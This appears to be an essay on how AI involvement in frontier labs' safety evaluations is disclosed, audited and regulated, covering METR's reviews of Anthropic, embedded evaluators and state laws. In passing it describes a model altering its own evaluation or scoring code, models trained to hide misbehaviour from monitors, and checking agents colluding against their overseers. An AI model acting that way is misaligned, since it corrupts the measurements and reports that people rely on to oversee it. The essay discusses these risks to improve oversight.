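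AI ratings can also become less accurate as the models being rated improve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges on a benchmark of digital work with an AI agent. The team tuned the agent on four earlier AI systems until it accepted about 3% of their work, as the human judges had. On two newer models, the AI judge accepted much more than the human judges did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's work, compared with 8.33%. So the human judges rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the AI judge accepted.

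Anthropic's estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Judging who led a task is different from judging whether a client would accept the work, and Anthropic may have compared its models' ratings with people's. But if its raters also overrate work by newer models, part of the increase is measurement error.

### Claude and its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, that staff had used the model to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could influence the systems meant to measure it. It did not think Opus 4.6 posed a significant risk of this kind, but it expected the problem to need more attention as models improved.

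A reader of that card learns which model did the work and roughly what it did, which is more than most AI statements in journals reveal, but not which scores depended on the model's fixes. A model can distort its own results without bad intentions. If it misunderstands a task in the test, it may "fix" the scoring code to match its misunderstanding, which raises its score.

Outside assessors of these companies also use the companies' models. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote a post about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers and noted that Claude had checked the maths but no second human had, so a reader can ask a person to check it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, which it mostly used to analyse data.

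### Errors that author and checker share

Two reviewers, A and B, each miss 10% of the faults in a piece of work. The share of faults that gets past both is

share A misses × share of those that B also misses.

Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, B misses 10% of what A missed, and 1% of faults get through. If B misses half of what A missed, 5% get through. Replacing B with an independent reviewer who misses 30% of all faults would leave only 3% undetected, so a reviewer with different blind spots can be more useful than a better reviewer with the same ones.

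Shared errors also make a check look more thorough than it was. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in another. An evaluator could estimate the total number of faults from two reviewers' lists in the same way:

estimated faults = (faults A found × faults B found) / faults both found

Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each reviewer finds 900. If the reviewers are independent, they have 810 in common, and the formula gives the correct total of 1,000. Together they find 990, so the evaluator knows that about ten remain. If B instead misses half of what A missed, they have 850 in common and the formula gives 953. Together they find 950, so the evaluator expects about three more faults when 50 remain.

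According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic says an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers missed. If the human reviewers missed 10% of all problems, adding Claude would reduce that to 6.7%. The one-third rate could mean that Claude tends to miss the same problems as humans, or that it catches only about a third of problems of any kind. Claude's success rate on problems that humans did catch would show which explanation is right. The figure also covers only problems that humans missed, but when Claude writes nine-tenths of the code, it matters more how often a Claude reviewer overlooks Claude's mistakes.

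Each additional copy of the same model probably helps less, because the faults that remain are the ones that are hard for that model. A model from another company may have different weaknesses, although companies train on much of the same text. Training can also teach a model to hide misbehaviour from the monitor that grades it, so *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) recommends testing each fix with a second monitor that has different blind spots and reporting the results to an independent body.

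Knowing how AI was involved in safety work matters for more than credit. Someone relying on two checks of a dangerous model needs to know whether the same model performed both, whereas a journal reader can ignore that AI polished a paper and judge the results.

### Signing work that nobody can reconstruct

Someone at the company approves each risk report, much as a Linux contributor signs a patch. That person is responsible for the report but may be unable to reconstruct the analysis behind it. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 transcripts of a new model at work and flags 40 as worrying. The signer can read all 40 in a day, but to find out what the agent missed, they have to read some of the other 9,960. If they read 300 of those at random and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain one. Nearly 100 transcripts with problems could still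 remain, and the behaviour that worries safety researchers most may be rarer than that.

A signed log of the agent's session would show the signer what the agent had read and when, but not whether it had judged each transcript correctly. Reading the log could also take as long as doing the analysis.

### An AI-use statement from alignment research

Published research sometimes includes a fuller account of AI involvement than companies give for their internal work. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied when programs that can inspect one another will cooperate, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. This matters for safety because some plans for controlling AI have agents check each other, and agents that cooperate too readily could collude against the people relying on them.

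Their AI-use statement sorts tasks by whether AI helped:

- AI gave feedback on methods and experimental design, checked mathematical arguments, wrote code, cleaned data, made figures, searched and analysed the literature, and contributed to the writing.
- AI did not propose hypotheses, interpret the experimental results or set the direction of the research.

The statement also lists seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the authors accept full responsibility for the contents.

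Agents built on Claude wrote most of the paper's 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months, while Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and statements themselves. Reading all the lines at 200 an hour would take a person about 20 working weeks. Lean's kernel checked every theorem, so readers can check the proofs without trusting anyone's account, though they still have to understand ten definitions and trust an existing library of logic.

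The paper's main experimental finding, that cooperation increases when programs know more about each other, depends partly on code that AI tools helped to write. The authors used this code to calculate equilibria and simulate populations of programs. A bug in it could change the finding even if every theorem were correct. The authors supply the code so others can rerun it, but rerunning it would reproduce any bug.

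Nobody outside the team can confirm the statement's denials. A researcher who asks a model for feedback on an experimental design may get a new hypothesis back. Writing up a result usually involves interpreting it, so the line between having "contributed to the writing" and having interpreted the results is unclear. The statement is still far more useful than the paragraph that 95 ICLR submissions shared, because it directs sceptical readers to the simulation code. The team also chose to give this much detail, and could have written a vaguer statement if it had something to hide.

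### What METR saw and readers did not

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. METR has reviewed some of this evidence, and its reviews show how much a public report can leave out.

In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed the discussion of AI doing AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people answer such surveys. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had actually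 taken 19% longer. People may therefore know that they used AI without knowing how much it contributed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists other evidence that the public could not see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR also contributed a short assessment to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. If a model had helped to produce the benchmark scores, any mistakes it made in them would have affected METR's assessment.

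*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but thinks that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

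Even an accurate internal productivity figure can support opposite conclusions about progress. Anthropic had estimated that its overall progress would double only if the boost to productivity were about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. A fourfold speed-up could therefore leave the company far from doubling its progress or close to it, depending on how faster labour is assumed to affect research progress, which nobody has tested well.

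METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on computing, headcount and AI use. The study estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

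METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company gave a believable reason, saying that it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and to describe which findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it shows. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress.

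### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given METR staff access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions to their reports but cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

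This access comes closer to revealing provenance than anything an editor or grant officer has. A frontier developer runs its own models on its own servers, so it probably has a more complete record of AI use than any author does. Evaluators on site can ask an engineer whether Claude wrote a test and, if so, ask for the session in which it did. To hide Claude's role from them, the company would have to withhold records and rely on every employee involved to keep quiet, whereas it could hide that role from the public by omitting or redacting a sentence in a report.

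Evaluators still have to ask how AI was involved in safety work. In its autumn assessment, METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in research overall came from AI, but that estimate doesn't show whether Claude designed a particular safety test or graded its results. At OpenAI, whether anyone examines AI's role in safety work depends on the scope agreed with each assessor.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about its systems. When an AI has done the analysis, closing that gap may not be enough, because the company's own staff may not fully understand the analysis either. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, wants repeatable tests and expert evaluators as well as access. Repeating a test with a different model as grader can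 expose a shared error without anyone having to reconstruct the original work.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR's unpaid work fits that principle easily. Accenture would have more to lose than METR by falling out with Anthropic, because it is a consultancy that helps businesses deploy AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

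### What the laws ask

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring developers to disclose who did their safety analysis. When large frontier developers release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report to the state on risks from using their models internally. They do not have to say whether an AI system designed, ran or graded the assessments. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that credited people with an analysis Claude had done might break it. A violation would be much harder to show if the developer said nothing about who did the analysis.

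New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. An incident report might reveal that an AI-built test had failed, but only after the failure had contributed to an incident.

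Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors, unlike readers of a published framework, can demand working papers. But if the audit mainly tests whether a developer kept the promises in its own framework, AI involvement will come up only where the framework mentions it. A developer could avoid the question by promising to evaluate every model without specifying who or what will do it.

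The White House accord of September 2026 may lead to outside checks on AI's role in safety work. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A basic internal control in accounting is that whoever prepares a figure doesn't also approve it. The same rule in safety work would stop a company from using one model both to run an evaluation and to check it, and an auditor could enforce it only by asking which model did each job. But the commitments are voluntary, and nothing yet requires the standards to cover AI systems as well as people.

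These arrangements create little risk of false accusation. People expect AI use at an AI company, so an engineer wrongly suspected of relying on Claude loses much less than a student or grant applicant would. A company that admits to AI involvement in its tests is more likely to be harmed. Critics could quote what Anthropic disclosed about Opus 4.6, but they would have had nothing to quote from a rival that used AI in the same way without disclosing it.

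### When nearly everything is AI-assisted

Linux maintainers stopped asking for an AI tag partly because so many contributors used AI and so few disclosed it. A similar argument applies even more strongly to frontier developers. If Claude writes over 90% of the code, a line in each safety report stating that AI assisted the work would almost always be true, and readers would soon skip it. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information on average when both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.29 bits when 95% of the answers are "yes".

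The objection is valid against both yes-or-no disclosures and percentages. A report that AI did 70% of an evaluation would leave out whether the remaining 30% included deciding what to test. It would also encourage the company to choose a flattering way of counting, as the range of figures from 1.9 times to over 45 times suggests.

A specific statement about AI involvement can be useful even where AI is used for everything. If Claude debugs every test at Anthropic, it still helps a reader to know that Opus 4.6 debugged the tests of Opus 4.6, because the risk would be different if the tests were for another model or another model had fixed them. A note that no second human had checked the maths in a risk assessment would also be useful at any company, and it becomes more informative as human checks become rarer.
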